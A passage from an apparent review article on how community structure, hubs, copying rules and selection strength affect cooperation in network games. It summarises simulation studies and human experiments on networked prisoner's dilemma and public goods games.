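Triangles are the hardest to control, but an experimenter could do so using the random network of triangles from Vukov and colleagues, in which each player belongs to two triangles. In one version, triangles would mostly share players with other triangles in the same community. In another, they would share players with triangles anywhere in the network. Both versions would have the same number of players and links, the same degrees and, in a large network, almost exactly the same number of triangles. Any difference in cooperation would have to come from the larger pattern of who is connected to whom. None of the five studies in the table makes this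 comparison.

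## Hubs and unequal numbers of neighbours

The effect of moving links may depend on players' degrees, even when each player's degree is held fixed. In *Structural heterogeneity mediates the effect of community structure on cooperation*, Xie, Cui and Lin found that communities went from lowering cooperation to raising it as a looser cap on links made players' degrees more unequal. They used the same kind of copying rule as Chen and colleagues, so the rule cannot have caused the reversal.

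If this is right, it could resolve much of the conflict, because the best-known evidence for keeping links inside communities comes from networks with hubs, and most of the evidence against doing so comes from networks without them. But it would also mean that hubs do something for a community that ordinary members can't.

### How a hub holds a community

In a community of one hub and 20 members, each member is linked to the hub and to two other members. T is 1.5, and players copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. If everyone cooperates, the hub earns 20 and each member earns 3. If one member defects, perhaps after copying an outsider, it earns 4.5, more than any other member. But the two members linked to it are also linked to the hub, which still earns 19, so they keep cooperating, and the defector copies the hub and cooperates again. It would keep defecting only if it had a defecting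 neighbour outside the community who earned more than 19.

In a community without a hub, where everyone has eight neighbours, a single defector earns 12 and no cooperator earns more than 8, so all eight neighbours copy the defector.

A hub can also spread defection through its community. If half of its 20 members cooperate at the start, a cooperating hub earns 10 and a defecting hub earns 15. Both earn far more than any member can, so all the members copy their hub. In the next round, the cooperating hub earns 20 and the defecting hub earns nothing, because all its members now defect. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes the same process under a noisier copying rule, and reports that cooperation is most frequent among the players with the most neighbours.

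Barry Cooper and colleagues tested this in *Establishing social cooperation* by simulating single scale-free communities at T = 1.7, with 30 per cent cooperators at the start and the hub's strategy fixed for the whole run. Defecting hubs earned more in the first round, but cooperating hubs were ahead by the second, and the gap then widened. After 2,000 rounds, no cooperators were left around a defecting hub, whatever the size of the community. With a cooperating hub, most runs ended in full cooperation, though fewer did in large communities.

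In the test, any player who compared itself with the hub copied it, so the hub's influence was assumed. That is reasonable when players add up their payoffs. Cooper and colleagues note that if payoffs were divided by the number of neighbours, hubs might need some other source of influence to keep cooperation high. Consistent with this, *Collective influence in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2016) cites earlier findings that cooperation drops to the low level of lattices when hubs stop mattering, and recovers if players with more neighbours are also more likely to be copied.

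### Two real networks and their randomised versions

Lozano and colleagues ran the temptation game on their two real networks, the e-mail network and the PGP network, which links users of the PGP encryption program. All players simultaneously copied their neighbour with the highest payoff. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each value of T, each starting with half of the players cooperating. The cooperation level is the average over 500 generations, after a settling-in period of 750.

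They then repeated the simulations on versions of both networks scrambled by degree-preserving swaps, which comes close to the designer's question.

| | E-mail network | PGP network |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,133 | 10,680 |
| Average number of neighbours | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Inside communities | members have similar numbers of links | a few members have most of the links |
| Between communities | many links | few links |
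| Cooperation as T rises from 1 to 2 | falls from nearly 100 to about 15 per cent | varies by 10 per cent at most, except at T = 2 |
| Original compared with scrambled, low T | more cooperation | less cooperation |
| Original compared with scrambled, high T | less cooperation | more cooperation |

Dissolving the communities would therefore raise cooperation in the e-mail network only when the temptation to defect is high, and in the PGP network only when it is low.

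The scrambled versions of the two networks behaved much alike, although people in the e-mail network have about twice as many neighbours. The difference between the originals must therefore come from something the swaps destroy. Lozano and colleagues argue that this is the community structure, and in particular the local hubs, their term for players with far more links than the rest of their community. They measured how far the number of links of each community's best-connected member exceeds the community's average. The result was about 5 for e-mail communities and between 5 and 35 for PGP communities.

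Local hubs explain the high-temptation results well. Most members of a PGP community are linked to its hub, so an outside defector can convert one member without converting the rest. An e-mail community has no such hub, and defection can spread into it through its many outside links.

Local hubs may also explain why the PGP communities reduce cooperation at low temptation, although Lozano and colleagues do not make this argument. Half of the players defect at the start, so many local hubs will be defectors and will turn their communities into defectors too. Such a community has few links to the outside and so has little chance of recovering, even when temptation is so low that cooperation would otherwise spread. Swaps give these communities more outside links.

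But the swaps also remove most of the triangles in both networks (before the swaps, about a quarter of the pairs of a person's neighbours are linked to each other). In the PGP network, they remove the tendency of well-connected people to be linked to each other, which is much weaker in the e-mail network. The experiment shows that the arrangement of links matters when everyone's number of neighbours stays the same, but not that communities are the part of the arrangement that matters.

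### Four artificial networks

To test their explanation, Lozano and colleagues defined two measures that can be computed for any network. The first, inequality inside communities, is the variance in members' normalised numbers of neighbours, averaged over communities. The second, connection between communities, is the density of links between them. The e-mail network has low inequality and high connection, while the PGP network has high inequality and low connection.

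They then built four artificial networks, one for each combination of high and low. Each has 10,000 players in 75 communities. The communities are either random networks, whose members have similar numbers of neighbours, or small scale-free networks with hubs. Random links then join players in different communities. Multiplying out the published settings gives roughly these numbers of neighbours per player:

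| Communities | Neighbours inside | Neighbours outside | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hubs, few links between (like PGP) | 6 | 0.15 | close to 50 per cent at almost any T |
| With hubs, many links between | 6 | 3.5 | high |
| Without hubs, few links between | 20 | 7 | lower at its best, then drops sharply |
| Without hubs, many links between (like e-mail) | 20 | about 25 | high at low T, then falls steeply |

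(Two slips in the published paper need correcting. Its table exchanges the descriptions of the two middle networks, as the degree distributions printed beside them show. And the printed linking probability for the last network would give each player about 490 outside neighbours, which would all but erase the communities. The clustering coefficient reported for that network fits about 25.)

The networks modelled on the two real ones behaved the same way. Lozano and colleagues conclude that hubs inside communities do more to keep cooperation stable as the temptation to defect rises, while links between communities do more to raise the level of cooperation.

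The evidence for the effect of hubs is weaker than it looks, because the four networks have different numbers of links, from about 30,000 to more than 200,000. Players have 27 or more neighbours in the networks without hubs, compared with 6 to 10 in the networks with hubs. Simulations usually show less cooperation when players have more neighbours, so this difference alone could explain some of the apparent benefit of hubs.

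The evidence for links between communities is better in one respect, because adding about 16,500 of them to the hub communities raised cooperation even though extra links usually lower it. But a designer with a fixed number of links would have to take them from inside the communities, and the results from the four networks don't show how much that would reduce cooperation.

The PGP-like network also shows what hubs do when they have hardly any contact with other communities. Its cooperation level stayed close to 50 per cent, the share of cooperators at the start. This is what one would expect if each hub fixed its community in the hub's own starting strategy, so that both cooperation and defection were stable.

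### Planting defectors

In a second paper, *Community connectivity and heterogeneity*, Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008) asked how well cooperation survives an attack. They started with everyone cooperating and turned the most central players into defectors. A player's centrality here depends on how many shortest paths between other players run through it, so players who link communities score highly.

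In the e-mail network, one defector in the most central position could end all cooperation if T was high enough. Converting about half a per cent of the members, five or six people, was enough to end it at any T. Ending cooperation in the PGP network required converting the most central quarter of the population, about 2,670 people. Converting the players with the most neighbours instead gave very similar results.

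More defectors did not always do more damage in the e-mail network. A toy network of 13 players shows why. It has three groups of four, each fully linked, and one central player linked to one member of each group. Everyone copies their best-paid neighbour:

| Defectors at the start | Final share cooperating |
|---|---|
| The central player | 0 |
| The central player and one of its neighbours | 10 of 13 if T is below 1.5, otherwise 0 |
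| The central player and two of its neighbours | 5 of 13 |
| The central player and all three neighbours | 0 |

A lone defector in the centre earns 3T from its three cooperating neighbours, who earn 3 each, so they all copy it and defection spreads to every group. If one of the neighbours also defects, the central player earns only 2T. When T is below 1.5, this is less than the 3 that each cooperating neighbour earns, so the cooperating groups keep cooperating and the central player later returns to cooperation.

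None of the groups has a hub, and the player who links them can make cooperation collapse in all of them. For a designer, this is a drawback of adding links between communities without hubs. Comparing the two real networks can't show how large the drawback is, because the PGP network is nine times as large and its members have half as many neighbours. The artificial networks are all the same size and gave a similar contrast, but they also differ in the number of neighbours.

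Luthi, Pestelacci and Tomassini (2007), in *Evolutionary Dilemmas in a Social Network*, found cooperation harder to destroy in a network of 942 researchers linked by joint papers. They let the simulation settle, then turned a well-connected cooperator and all its cooperating neighbours into defectors. Where cooperation had been high, it fell, sometimes a long way, and then recovered. Players followed a gentler rule than copying the best, so defection had less chance to spread through a group.

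Tightly linked communities in this network mostly settled on a single strategy, and cooperators held the positions with the most neighbours. *Cooperation and community structure in social networks* (2008), by the same team, reported a similar pattern, in which clusters of cooperators survived because they were well linked to each other. But the 2007 study has no scrambled version of the network for comparison, so it doesn't show whether cooperation would have done better or worse without the communities.

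### Links between hubs

If hubs determine how their communities behave, links between hubs should matter more than other links between communities. Cooper and colleagues built this idea into their "Community-Hub" model, which also has a parameter for moving links out of communities.

Players arrive one at a time. Some newcomers start a community, become its hub, and send eight links to earlier hubs. All other newcomers join a random community and make four links. Each of the four goes to a member of the newcomer's own community with probability η, called cohesion, and otherwise to a player anywhere in the network. In both cases, the newcomer chooses the player by preferential attachment.

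With 10,000 players and the standard settings, this gives about 1,250 communities with an average of eight members, and nine links per player. Changing η leaves the total at about 45,000:

| Cohesion η | Links inside | Links between hubs | Other links between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 17,500 | 10,000 | about 17,500 |
| 0 | almost none | 10,000 | about 35,000 |

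Cooperation was highest when η was close to 1, fell as η dropped to 0.5, and then rose somewhat as η fell further to 0. Cooperation was high at every η when newcomers made only two links each, but only near η = 1 when they made more. So, starting from strong communities, moving ordinary members' links out reduced cooperation unless the network had few links to begin with.

But in the best networks, more than a fifth of all links still run between communities, and all of these join two hubs. Cooperation also rose when each new hub made seven links to earlier hubs instead of four, even though this increased the total number of links.

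The model fixes the number of players, communities and links, but not how many links or different neighbours each player has. At lower η, newcomers can link to the best-connected players anywhere, so the largest hubs should grow at the expense of local ones. In a cohesive network, the second member of a community can link only to the community's hub, so it places all four of its links there and plays the hub four times per round. Moving links out of communities replaces such strong ties with separate, weaker ones. In the exact theory for weak selection, this change alone makes cooperation harder.

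Many small communities also make the outcome more predictable. In scale-free networks without communities, runs with the same settings fell into two groups, one with high cooperation and one with low. In the Community-Hub networks, nearly every run ended close to full cooperation. A plausible reason is that cooperation in a scale-free network depends on what a handful of hubs do early on, whereas the Community-Hub networks have 1,250 hubs, so there are always some that succeed as cooperators and that the others can copy.

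Other studies disagree about whether links between hubs help cooperation. The review by Szabó and Fáth reports that cooperation disappears when these links are removed. *Diversity and critical behavior in prisoner's dilemma game* (Yun, Masuda and Kahng, 2010) also attributes higher cooperation to such links. Its network grows by replacing each link with a diamond of four links, and a shortcut joins the diamond's two new players with probability p. Cooperation was higher with all the shortcuts than with none, at every T.

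Not all of the shortcuts link hubs. The network has 10,924 players and 16,384 links, plus up to 5,461 shortcuts. Of these shortcuts, 4,096 come from the last step of growth and join players who have only two other neighbours each. Each of the 4,096 closes two triangles, and the network has no triangles without shortcuts. Cooperation rose when the number of links grew by a third, but the hubs may not account for the whole increase.

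*Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) compares scale-free networks with the same list of neighbour counts and finds very different levels of cooperation. Direct links between hubs can make cooperation fragile in these networks, because a defecting hub easily converts a neighbouring cooperating hub to defection.

Timing can reconcile these findings. In the example of the hub with 20 members, the defecting hub earns more than the cooperating one in the first round and much less in the second. A link between the two therefore spreads defection if they compare payoffs after the first round, and cooperation if they compare after the second. Under copy-the-best, the cooperating hub compares itself with the defecting hub immediately and switches to defection. Under the gentler rules, it picks one neighbour at random and has only a 1 in 21 chance of picking the other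 hub, so it will usually still be cooperating after the first round. Links between hubs should therefore be safer for cooperation under the rules that Chen and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues used than under the rule of Lozano and colleagues.

### How much of the conflict hubs explain

The studies that vary communities now line up as follows:

| Study | Numbers of neighbours | Held constant | Effect of stronger communities |
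|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | similar | similar numbers of neighbours | less cooperation with more clustering |
| Jiang and Perc, both groups regular at first | similar | total links | more cooperation at low T; at high T, best with some links between |
| Lozano and colleagues, e-mail | similar inside communities | total and each player's number | more at low T, less at high T |
| Lozano and colleagues, PGP | local hubs | total and each player's number | less at low T, more at high T |
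| Chen and colleagues | hubs | total links | more over a large range of T |
| Cooper and colleagues | hubs, linked to each other | total links | more, once over half of members' links are inside |

At high temptation, strong communities consistently help cooperation where they have hubs and hurt it where they don't. This explains why Chen and colleagues' results conflict with those from networks with near-equal numbers of neighbours, and it agrees with the experiment in which Xie, Cui and Lin varied the cap. Results from the e-mail network and from Jiang and Perc's regular groups also agree over the whole range of T, although the first study used real people's contacts and the copy-the-best rule, and the second used artificial groups and a gentler rule.

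The results at low temptation fit less well. The PGP communities have hubs but still did worse than their scrambled version at low temptation, whereas Chen and colleagues found an advantage for strong communities over most of the range. The copying rule may not explain the difference, because Lozano and colleagues got qualitatively the same results, with steeper falls in cooperation, when they repeated their simulations on the original networks with a gentler rule. The difference might come from the number of communities. Chen and colleagues had only three, each with 2,000 players and many hubs, so a community was unlikely to be stuck with whatever strategy one hub started with.

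More inequality in the number of neighbours does not always help cooperation. Under weak selection, a single star, which is about as unequal as a network can be, never favours cooperation. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) reports a similar limit for group games on scale-free networks. In these networks, newcomers link to a player with k neighbours with a probability proportional to k^γ, so a higher γ means larger hubs. As γ rose, cooperation first became slightly easier and then harder, though the paper notes that γ may also change the clustering. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, also found that moderate inequality served cooperation best. Communities will therefore not necessarily help cooperation more as their hubs grow.

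None of these studies separates the effect of the number of links between communities from the effect of which players hold them, but swapping links could. If the hub of community A is linked to an ordinary member of community B, and the hub of B to an ordinary member of A, these two links can be replaced with one between the hubs and one between the ordinary members. The swap doesn't change any player's number of neighbours, the number of links between communities or the modularity. If cooperation rose after many such swaps, a designer could use links between communities to raise cooperation without moving any more links out of communities.

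## How players change their strategy

Hubs can explain why many simulations disagree with one another, but not why simulations on networks without hubs show an effect of moving links where exact theory predicts none. The theory assumes weak selection and covers only certain update rules, and either restriction could explain the discrepancy.

### One network under weak and strong selection

Wu, Rong and Yang (2015), in *Impact of heterogeneous activity and community structure on the evolutionary success*, varied the strength of selection while keeping the network the same. Their main network has 379 scientists and 914 links, each joining two people who had written a paper together. They compared it with versions scrambled by degree-preserving swaps, which broke up the communities as far as possible. They repeated the comparison on an artificial network of 400 players, 858 links and 15 communities.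 Both comparisons keep the total number of links and every player's degree fixed, so they directly test the designer's question.

The players use the donation game with c added to every payoff and the results divided by b. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays c/b. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 + c/b and the cooperator gets 0. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, with w = 0.01 for weak selection and w = 1 for strong selection. At w = 1, a cooperator whose neighbours all defect has zero fitness, so nobody copies it.

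In each round, all players update at once. Each adopts the strategy of one player chosen from itself and its neighbours, with probability proportional to fitness. The paper describes this as a variation of the birth–death process, but it is a form of imitation updating, because the candidates compete for each site. Cooperation does much worse under true birth–death updating.

Half of the players cooperate at the start, and a run ends when everyone has the same strategy. The measure is the share of 500,000 runs that cooperators win. A 2014 version of the paper by Wu and colleagues used 100,000 runs and reached the same main conclusions. Players are picked at random to play in one set of runs, while in the other, scientists with more joint papers play more often.

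| Selection | Who plays | Cooperation's chance of winning, with communities compared with scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Random players | Almost the same |
| Weak | Active players more often | Lower |
| Strong | Random players | Higher |
| Strong | Active players more often | Higher |

The artificial network gave similar results. Moving links out of communities made cooperation less likely under strong selection and had almost no effect under weak selection unless some players were more active than others.

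Wu and colleagues attribute the strong-selection result to the steady income that members of a cooperating community get from each other, which helps them withstand repeated invasions by defectors. They also say that natural selection always favours defectors on the scrambled network because it is close to well mixed, but this contradicts the formula they use for random regular networks. Players on the scrambled network still have only about five neighbours each, and under that formula cooperation has the advantage when b/c is above k + 2, or about 6.8 here. Part of the benefit may also come from triangles, which every paper with three authors creates and the swaps remove.

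They explain the null result by saying that evolution under weak selection is mostly random drift. But cooperators' chance of winning fell towards zero as the cost rose, so payoffs clearly mattered. If drift had decided the outcome, cooperators would have won about half of the runs at every c/b, since they started with half of the players.

Exact theory explains the match better. Yu-Ting Chen's theorem implies that two regular networks of the same size and degree should have the same whole curve, not only the same threshold. The scientists' network isn't regular, so the theorem applies only roughly, and it doesn't guarantee that the theory predicts the height of the curve. The formula for an infinite network predicts that cooperators always win when b/c is above 6.8. They didn't, which the paper attributes to the network's small size and unequal degrees.

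Unequal activity takes the model further from the theory, because some players collect payoffs much more often than others. Under weak selection, it lowered cooperation's chance of winning at every cost of cooperating. The paper's explanation is that most players then earn almost nothing from the game, so strategies take over their sites by chance, while communities keep any cooperation that arises from spreading. Under strong selection, unequal activity hurt cooperation when b/c was above about 13 and helped when it was lower. A community of very active players can occasionally turn fully cooperative, and defectors then find it hard to invade because its members keep earning payoffs.

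The paper is inconsistent about weak selection. It concludes that communities harm cooperation under weak selection, but its results for random players show almost no difference. In a robustness check starting with 20 or 80 per cent cooperators, it reports that communities help under both weak and strong selection. The safest reading is that communities make little difference under weak selection if everyone plays equally often. If some play more often than others, the direction of the effect is uncertain.

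### Who competes with whom

The update rule determines which players a cooperator competes with. Under death–birth updating, it competes with players two steps away. Under birth–death updating, a player's offspring replaces a random neighbour, so a cooperator can be replaced by the offspring of the neighbours it helps.

With rivals one step away instead of two, the exact theory's condition for cooperation, b(t₃ − t₁) > c × t₂, becomes

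b(t₂ − t₁) > c × t₁

On a regular network t₁ is N − 1 and t₂ is N − 2, so the condition becomes −b > c(N − 1), which is never true if b and c are positive. However the links are arranged, a cooperator's help strengthens its competitors enough to cancel the advantage of having cooperative neighbours.

Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) prove this in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* for every network in which each player's tie strengths add up to the same total. To show the contrast between the rules, they join two large groups of equal size, one a ring and the other fully linked, with very weak ties. Under death–birth updating, the threshold ratio approaches 4, even though players in the fully linked group have very many neighbours, while under birth–death updating no ratio is high enough.

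Letting players keep their own strategy also makes cooperation harder. Suppose that, if payoffs had no influence, a player would keep its strategy with probability q and otherwise copy a random neighbour. Death–birth updating has q = 0 and imitation updating has q = 1/(k + 1). Fotouhi and colleagues give a general formula for such cases, and putting in the meeting times for a regular network gives

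(b/c)* = [(1 + q)N − 2]/[(1 − q)N/k − 2]

For 100 players with ten neighbours each, the threshold rises from 12.25 at q = 0 to 49 at q = 0.5. At q = 0.8 the formula's denominator reaches zero, and beyond that point selection can never favour cooperation. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, also found that giving weight to a player's own strategy always hindered cooperation under weak selection and made it unreachable past a tipping point. The threshold formula has no term for the position of links.

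Under pairwise comparison, a player picks one neighbour at random and is more likely to copy that neighbour the more it earned. Weak selection never favours cooperation in the ordinary donation game under this rule on a regular network. Whether cooperation can win therefore depends on the rule, but under all of these rules, moving links makes no difference when selection is weak, as long as the network stays regular and connected.

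### When groups compete as groups

Ties of unequal strength can reverse the result for birth–death updating. Allen, Lippner and Nowak left open whether any network could favour cooperation under that rule. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* proves that every network of at least six players with a path that visits each player once can do so at any benefit-to-cost ratio above 1, if its ties have suitable strengths.

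The simplest construction is a row of six players that splits into two groups of three. In each group, one player is hardly ever replaced, because its neighbour sends nearly all its offspring to the third member. The protected player's strategy spreads to the other two, so each group soon has a single strategy. The groups then compete as units, with payoffs close to b − c for each cooperator and 0 for each defector.

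These groups behave like small communities, but they arise from the strengths of the ties, so moving equally strong links may not have the same effect. A numerical check cited in the paper found no connected network of three to eight players with equally strong ties in which birth–death updating favours cooperation.

Communities can also fail to help cooperation when a group's success doesn't affect how far its members spread. Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs*, modelled well-mixed groups on a network, with rare migration between groups that was independent of birth and death. Selection did not favour cooperation unless a group's overall fitness directly affected migration out of it. They explain that this is because cooperation takes place within groups and the network only affects migration between them.

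This seems to contradict the island model of Allen and colleagues, in which cooperation does best when the ties between islands are very weak. The update rule probably accounts for the difference. Under death–birth updating, players on other islands also compete for a vacant site, and fitter players are more likely to win it. The strategy of a prosperous cooperative island therefore spreads to other islands more often. The model of separate groups leaves out this link between fitness and migration.

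### What the rule changes in simulations

The results of simulations under strong selection depend even more on the update rule. In Roca and colleagues' simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, lattices clearly raised cooperation only when players copied their best-paid neighbour. The choice of network made almost no difference under the proportional rule, in which players copy a random better-paid neighbour, and very little when players chose among their own and their neighbours' strategies in proportion to payoffs. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) reports the same pattern.

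This seems hard to reconcile with the simulations of Chen and colleagues and of Jiang and Perc, which used the proportional rule and found large effects. Different payoffs explain part of the discrepancy. Roca and colleagues varied S, the payoff a cooperator gets from a defector, between −1 and 0. Chen and colleagues and Jiang and Perc kept S at 0, the mildest value in that range, and many of their networks also had hubs. If a cooperator loses more to each defector, a proportional rule may leave little cooperation for moving links to change.

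Roca and colleagues also took the lattice with eight neighbours per player and reshuffled links at random with a probability of 1 per cent, keeping everyone's degree the same. This shortens the paths between distant players but leaves most triangles intact. The outcomes were almost identical to those on the original lattice under every rule they tried, including copy-the-best. Higher probabilities gave very similar results as long as the clustering remained. The lattice has no communities, so the experiment isn't a full test of moving links into or out of them, but it suggests that a few shortcuts between distant parts of a network change little, and that the effect of moving many links depends on how many triangles disappear.

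Researchers have long debated whether players should update all at once or one at a time. Huberman and Glance showed in 1993 that cooperation in one of Nowak and May's games vanished when players updated one at a time. Roca and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results in most games, and traced the 1993 finding to a small region of payoffs under the copy-the-best rule. The timing of updates is therefore unlikely to be the main reason studies of communities disagree.

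The choice between summed and averaged payoffs may matter more. In *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) analysed death–birth updating with averaged payoffs and weak selection. They report that networks with equal degrees have lower thresholds for cooperation than networks with unequal degrees and the same average degree. Simulations with hubs usually show the opposite.

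Making each tie's strength inversely proportional to the product of its players' degrees could reverse the order. A tie between two players with two neighbours each is then 100 times as strong as a tie between two hubs with 20 each. Under these conditions, strengthening the ties of ordinary members does more good than relying on hubs.

### Which conflicts the rules can explain

The update rule and the strength of selection account for some of the published disagreements about links, but not all:

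| Disagreement | Difference in rules | Does it explain the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues find an effect, exact theory finds none | Payoffs matter a lot in the simulations and very little in the theory | Largely; Wu and colleagues got both results by changing w alone |
| Chen and colleagues favour links inside, Jiang and Perc favour some between | Same copying rule, except that players update all at once or one at a time | No; hubs are a better candidate |
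| Communities lower the threshold in Pires and Broom's group game under death–birth updating but raise it under birth–death | The rule is the only difference | Yes |
| Hubs help in simulations and hinder in the theory for weak selection | Summed or averaged payoffs, strong or weak selection | Probably |

The contrast between the e-mail and PGP networks doesn't belong on this list, because Lozano and colleagues used the same rule on both.

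How much the placement of links matters to a network designer depends on the strength of selection, which is how much payoffs influence the strategies people adopt. If the game is one small influence on behaviour among many, and degrees stay equal, placement hardly matters. If people mostly copy whoever earns more, it can matter a great deal, and hubs, triangles and the temptation to defect determine whether cooperation rises or falls.

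Researchers have only begun to study update rules in their own right. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) keeps the network fixed and varies the rule within a broad family, on networks where players interact in groups as well as in pairs. It finds that a single number captures the rule's effect on cooperation, and that rules drawing on more diverse information favour cooperation more. The paper cautions that a claim about whether a structure helps cooperation may be incomplete unless it specifies the update rule.

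### Players who respond to their partners

In nearly all of these models, a player either cooperates with every neighbour or defects against every neighbour. People can treat each partner differently, which weakens the argument that communities shelter cooperators.

Suppose two neighbours play repeatedly, and each cooperates with probability p if the other cooperated last time and with probability q if the other defected. (This q is not the q in the formula above.) If both use the same p and q, the share of rounds in which each cooperates settles at q/(1 − p + q). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this is 50 per cent. Raising q to 0.24 increases it to 71 per cent, because the players return to cooperating sooner after a defection.

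Such players are also harder to exploit. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a constant defector earns 3 per round from an unconditional cooperator, but only 0.3 from a partner with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. Two players with these values of p and q each earn 1 per round from each other. They lose much less than unconditional cooperators do from a link to a defector outside the community, so they have less reason to avoid it.

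Gianetto and Heydari (2015) let these two probabilities, reciprocity and forgiveness, evolve along with trust in the first round. Every player began with random values for all three, and the payoffs T and S were drawn at random from the range that makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. After each set of 50 rounds, players compared themselves with a random neighbour and were more likely to learn from one who had done better. A player who learned moved its strategy halfway towards the neighbour's.

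Gianetto and Heydari's set of networks included the ring, the fully linked group, and scale-free, random, small-world and lattice networks. Modularity increased forgiveness the most. Compared with the fully linked group, reciprocity rose by only about half and trust by about a fifth. Gianetto and Heydari argue that communities keep outsiders from exploiting forgiving players, and that forgiveness has to come first because half of the early moves are defections. Trust and forgiveness also depended less on the payoffs in modular networks.

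To find out which feature of the networks mattered most, they used principal component analysis, which combines measurements that vary together into a few composite scales. The measurements were the three strategy probabilities and five properties of the networks. The first scale captured 83 per cent of all the variation. A property's loading shows how much it contributes to that scale:

| Network property | Loading on the first scale |
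|---|---|
| Modularity Q | 0.373 |
| Average number of neighbours | −0.366 |
| Transitivity (how often a player's neighbours are linked) | −0.360 |
| Average path length | 0.335 |
| Girth (length of the shortest loop) | 0.224 |

Modularity has the largest loading and lies almost exactly along the same scale as the strategy probabilities, which is the basis for the claim that it is the most important structural factor. But its loading is only 0.007 larger than that of the average number of neighbours. The analysis shows which properties vary together, but it can't show which ones cause cooperation. The study didn't hold the total number of links or the degrees fixed, so having few neighbours could explain the result about as well as communities do.

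### Sparse cliques and the links between them

The second study by Gianetto and Heydari (2016) covers four games, more modular networks (Q up to nearly 0.9), and selection from very weak to strong. Players updated their strategies one at a time and averaged their payoffs over their neighbours, so hubs had no payoff advantage. Modularity again helped cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation dropped in networks whose communities were densely linked inside. For this reason, some of the most modular networks had less cooperation than less modular ones. Gianetto and Heydari concluded that communities have to be sparsely linked inside to sustain cooperation.

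They then took the network with the highest cooperation across the four games, a set of small cliques, and added links between neighbouring cliques one at a time, without creating new triangles or squares. Each link raised average reciprocity across the games by about 1 per cent of its level in the fully linked network. After ten links it had risen by 10 per cent, although modularity fell by 9 per cent over the experiment. Reciprocity also rose in the prisoner's dilemma, while forgiveness did not change.

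This looks like evidence against the 2015 conclusion, because cooperation rose as Q fell. Both results make sense if the modular networks of 2015 did well mainly because they were sparse. Gianetto and Heydari instead attribute the rise to what they call the community motif, a triangle with one extra link leading out of it, which ties a player into a cohesive group and connects that group to another. Every added link increased both the number of these motifs and the number of links between cliques, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

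Because the links were added rather than moved, the total number of links rose, and so did the degrees of the players at each end. Extra links make cooperation harder in most models, so the increase in cooperation is more striking. But this result doesn't show what would happen if each new link had to be taken from inside a clique. Moving a link out of a dense clique might help cooperation in two ways, by thinning the clique and by connecting it to others, but moving one out of a clique of three would destroy its only triangle.

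A companion experiment added links to a scale-free network that had no loops. Cooperation, averaged over the four games, rose as the shortest loop became longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, longer loops reduced trust and forgiveness, and even a single triangle reduced forgiveness. Gianetto and Heydari suggest that the paths that let players coordinate also let defection in. For reactive players on such a network, a link between communities can therefore help in one game and hurt in another.

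### Games that change with behaviour

The game two players play can also depend on their previous moves. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) models neighbours whose next donation game has benefit b₁ if both cooperate and a lower benefit, b₂, if either defects. Each player still uses a single strategy with everyone.

For two large stars joined at their hubs, the threshold under death–birth updating falls from 2.5 to 1.92 when the gap between b₁ and b₂ equals the cost of cooperating. The change of game also makes cooperation possible under pairwise comparison, where selection never favours it in the ordinary donation game on a regular network. On large regular networks, cooperation does better than defection if b₁ − b₂ is more than twice the cost. That condition doesn't depend on the number of neighbours or on where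 the links are, provided the population is much larger than both the number of neighbours and b₂. In a population of 100 with b₂ = 100, the gap has to be about four times the cost.

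## Experiments with people

The arguments about hubs, triangles and links between communities mostly rely on the assumption that players copy neighbours with high payoffs. If people follow other rules, the arguments on both sides could fail.

### From cliques to a random network

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, came closest to testing the designer's question. They placed 24 people on a network of 60 links where everyone had five neighbours, and used five versions of it. One version had four separate cliques of six, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. They then made three versions with weaker communities by swapping links without changing anyone's number of neighbours. The fifth was a random regular network.

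| Network | Links between the original groups | Q | Clustering coefficient | Games played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate cliques | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two pairs of joined cliques | 4 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Ring of four near-cliques | 8 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 8 |
| The ring after four random swaps | about 13 | about 0.5 | 0.41 | 4 |
| Random regular network | about 47 | about 0 | 0.09 | 4 |

(The link counts and Q follow from the swaps. In the last two rows they are the values to expect from random placement.)

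Participants played a public goods game, a group version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each of ten rounds, a player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. For every point contributed, the contributor and each of their five neighbours received 0.4 points. The contributor therefore lost 0.6 points, while the neighbours gained 2 in total. If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 24 points a round, compared with 10 if nobody contributed.

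Contributions declined over the ten rounds in much the same way on all five networks. Suri and Watts found no significant difference in any round (the smallest P-value was 0.17) and no noticeable difference between groups or individuals. But they ran only three to eight games per network, and games differed a lot by chance in the first round, before the network could matter. Games that started high also tended to stay high, so a moderate effect of communities could have gone unnoticed.

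Exact theory also predicts no effect here. Since players make the same contribution to every neighbour, the game is a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 3.3. On any connected network of 24 players with five neighbours each, selection favours cooperation only if that ratio is above 7.9, so the theory predicts that it would not favour cooperation on any of the connected versions. However, the participants can't have followed the theory's copying rule, because they saw their neighbours' contributions but not their payoffs.

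Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, also used cliques and random regular networks with five neighbours per player, but with a prisoner's dilemma. They mainly studied what happens when people can change partners. The payoffs were again unfavourable, and fixed networks did not raise cooperation.

### Why the cliques made no difference

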